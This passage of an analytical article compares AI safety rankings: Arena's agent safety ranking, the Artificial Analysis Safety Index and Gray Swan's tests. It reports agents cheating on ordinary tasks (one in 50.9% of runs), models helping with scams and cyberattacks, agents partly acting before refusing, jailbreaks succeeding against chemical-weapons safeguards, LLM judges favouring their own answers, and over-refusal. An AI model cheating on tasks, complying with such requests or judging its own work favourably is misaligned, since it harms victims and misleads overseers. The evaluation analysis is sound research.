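| M3.1 Flash (MiniMax) | 44.2% |

These differences are much too large to be due to chance. The two lowest rates differ by 4.8 percentage points, and the margin of error would be about 2.4 points even if the five runs of each request always had the same result, leaving effectively 735 observations per model.

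A vote-based ranking could hardly detect them. Suppose such requests made up 1% of an arena's prompts, visitors always preferred a refusal to compliance, and Inkling 2 Small and M3.1 Flash differed only in their compliance rates. Inkling would then lead by only about 1.4 points. If visitors preferred compliance, it would fall behind.

Repeating a request increased the chance of getting help. Over five attempts, the average rate rose from about 15% to 28.8%, and the rate for M3.1 Flash from 44.2% to 68.3%. Arena ran each request five times with no person following up, so the higher figures more likely count the requests on which at least one run succeeded. 凤凰网科技 instead describes the increase as the models' defences loosening when someone asks again.

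If so, they show that compliance depends heavily on the request. If M3.1 Flash had the same 44.2% chance of complying with every request, at least one of five runs would succeed for

1 − (1 − 0.442)^5 ≈ 95%

of requests. The actual figure of 68.3% means that the model consistently refused some requests and often complied with others. A single average hides this. Two models with the same rate could present quite different risks if one complies occasionally with everything and the other always complies with scams.

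The compliance rate was higher for scams (18.9%) than for cyberattacks (11.6%). This may mean that safety training covers hacking better than deception, or that fraudulent messages look more like ordinary writing. The café owner's invented reviews would belong with the scams, where compliance was higher.

In the test, models complied in 26.9% of runs when their first move was to use a tool, compared with 2.1% when they first replied in words. If the overall rate was 15%, about half of the runs began with a tool. Making agents write something first wouldn't necessarily make them safer, because a model that is about to refuse has little reason to use a tool. Still, in 29.5% of cases, a model took at least one action and then refused. Some of those actions may have been harmless, such as opening a file, but an agent may also have done part of the damage before refusing. Text battles can't reveal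 this, because a model that refuses in a chat has given no help.

Arena calls the ranking a preview. It covers only open-weight models so far, but Arena plans to test closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini in the same way. Arena thinks models should refuse every request in the test, so a model that refused everything would score a perfect 0%. Inkling 2 Small may have good judgement or may just refuse a lot, and finding out which would require testing it on harmless requests as well.

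### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Two days before Arena's ranking appeared, the testing company Artificial Analysis released an index that does include harmless requests. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains the design, which combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones. Like Arena's agent safety ranking, the index replaces both the visitors' prompts and their votes.

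The Safety Index has five components. Four are based on public tests: FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and the over-refusal test OR-Bench. The fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, is the company's own test of whether a model still refuses when the user disguises a harmful request or tries to get around the model's safeguards. At launch, the index covered 56 models.

Artificial Analysis calculates two rates, the share of harmful requests a model refuses (R) and the share of harmless ones it answers (C). The final score is a weighted mean that gives more weight to refusals. With an ordinary weighted average, the formula would be

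score = λ × R + (1 − λ) × C, with λ greater than 0.5

The choice of λ, the weight the combined score gives to refusing harmful requests, can reverse the order of two models. Suppose a strict model refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while a more permissive model refuses 88% and answers 90%. With λ at 0.6, the permissive model leads by 88.8 to 86.8. With λ at 0.7, the strict one leads by 89.6 to 88.6. They tie when λ is two-thirds, where one more harmful answer counts as much as two unnecessary refusals. No experiment can determine whether that is the right trade-off, so the two separate rates are more informative than the combined score.

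The company ran the open-weight models itself, without any separate safety classifier, and reached the closed models through their developers' own services. It wanted to imitate a motivated person, who could download an open model and run it without one. The scores therefore include the effect of any filter in a closed model's service, but not of filters that could be added to an open model. This fairly measures what a determined user could obtain, but it may understate the safety of a product that runs an open model behind a good filter.

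Artificial Analysis limits the first version of its index to harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. Under a risk taxonomy developed with NVIDIA, Microsoft and other partners, the index now covers offensive cyber operations, self-harm, child safety and weapons of mass destruction, among other areas. Flattery, deception by the model and manipulative design are planned for later versions. The index also leaves out bias, ideological preference and data privacy, where the right answer depends on judgement or context.

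The narrow scope makes the results easier to defend, but it excludes much of what arenas handle badly. A model's score would barely change if it praised the café owner's reckless borrowing plan or refused to write flyers against some governments but not others. *Alignment Leaderboard*, another automated ranking, covers a wider range of behaviours. It has 37 in 6 categories, including admitting uncertainty, resisting flattery, accepting corrections and refusing harmful requests. But the wider range also leaves more to the grader's judgement.

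### Comparing the orders

Few models have published results on both a safety ranking and a user-preference ranking, and the safety rankings measure different things. The Coding Index of 22 November is useful for comparison because it reflects users' reactions and includes several of the same models. Safety results for two more models come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a collection of tests by the security start-up Gray Swan. One test measures how often a single attempt to bypass a model's chemical weapons safeguards succeeds.

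| Model | Safety result | Place in the Coding Index (69 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | among the highest in Arena's Alignment Index | 2nd |
| Gemini 4 Neon | safeguards failed in 5.7% of attempts (Gray Swan) | 4th |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | safeguards failed in 1.4% of attempts (Gray Swan) | 6th |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | among the highest in Arena's Alignment Index | 13th |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | second-lowest compliance of 15 open-weight models | 24th |

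Claude Opus 5.5 does well on both kinds of ranking and briefly led the text ranking in September, so a model can be popular and still behave carefully. GPT-6.1 Sol was near the top for alignment in October, but no OpenAI model was in the top 15 of the text ranking in late November. Newer models released in between may explain some of that difference. Gemini 4 Neon is slightly ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra in coding, but its safeguards on chemical weapons failed about four times as often.

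This is too little data to calculate a meaningful correlation, and most of the models in the table are strong. But it is enough to show that one ranking can't substitute for the other. A company that chose between Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Astra by coding score alone would have picked the model with weaker safeguards.

Safety rankings can also disagree. Grok 4.7 was among the best models in Arena's Alignment Index, but in Gray Swan's test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, it cheated in 50.9% of runs, compared with 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan wrote 25 scenarios to see whether agents would cheat, whereas Arena observed whatever tasks users brought, which may rarely have given agents a chance to cheat. So the prompt mix also matters for safety rankings that don't rely on visitors' votes.

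### Deciding, grading and updating

A separate safety ranking moves the decision about what a model should refuse from the visitors to the organisation that runs the test. Few people would object to a model refusing to help break into somebody's email account. But some test designers would treat the Oversight Board's flyers against the king of Thailand as legitimate speech, while others would treat them as a request to break the law. Arena's set of 735 requests contains many such decisions, and a model's compliance rate is only as meaningful as those decisions. Artificial Analysis avoids most of these disputes by limiting its test to universally condemned harms, which leaves the difficult cases unmeasured.

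Automatic grading is biased too. In a study announced in September 2026, Arena found that LLM judges choose their own answers 70% more often than people do. If people chose a model's answer in 40 of 100 battles, that model as judge would choose it in 68. LLM judges also penalize ethical refusals less than visitors do. This could affect AutoEval, which Arena introduced in July to score new models until enough human votes come in. Arena calibrates these scores, but if the calibration doesn't cover refusals separately, a cautious model's score might start too high and drop as visitors vote.

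Judging whether a run gave real help is easier than judging which of two answers is better, so self-preference may matter less in the agent safety ranking. Other grading errors still matter, especially for the safest models. If the graders wrongly marked 2% of harmless runs as compliance and made no other mistakes, Inkling 2 Small's true rate would be about 1.6% instead of 3.6%. More than half of its measured compliance would then be grading error. The rate for M3.1 Flash would fall only from 44.2% to about 43.1%. Checking a few hundred runs by hand would show how common grading errors are.

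Fixed tests also become less useful as models improve. HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, was once a common way to compare refusals. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page now marks the test as saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best models. Results from different versions aren't interchangeable. The original test applies 16 attack methods to each request and grades the replies with a classifier, while Stanford's HELM Safety ranking sends the requests directly and uses a different grader. A model can do well on the direct version and badly on the original.

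Public questions can also end up in training data, so that a model learns to refuse those requests without becoming more careful in general. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason, so outsiders can't check whether each item deserves a refusal. Arena could instead build new tests from the requests that visitors keep sending. Developers may already have received some of these conversations under its data-sharing policy, so Arena would have to exclude any it has shared or use new ones before sharing them. It would also need to run older models on each new set, since a lower compliance rate could otherwise mean either safer models or easier requests.
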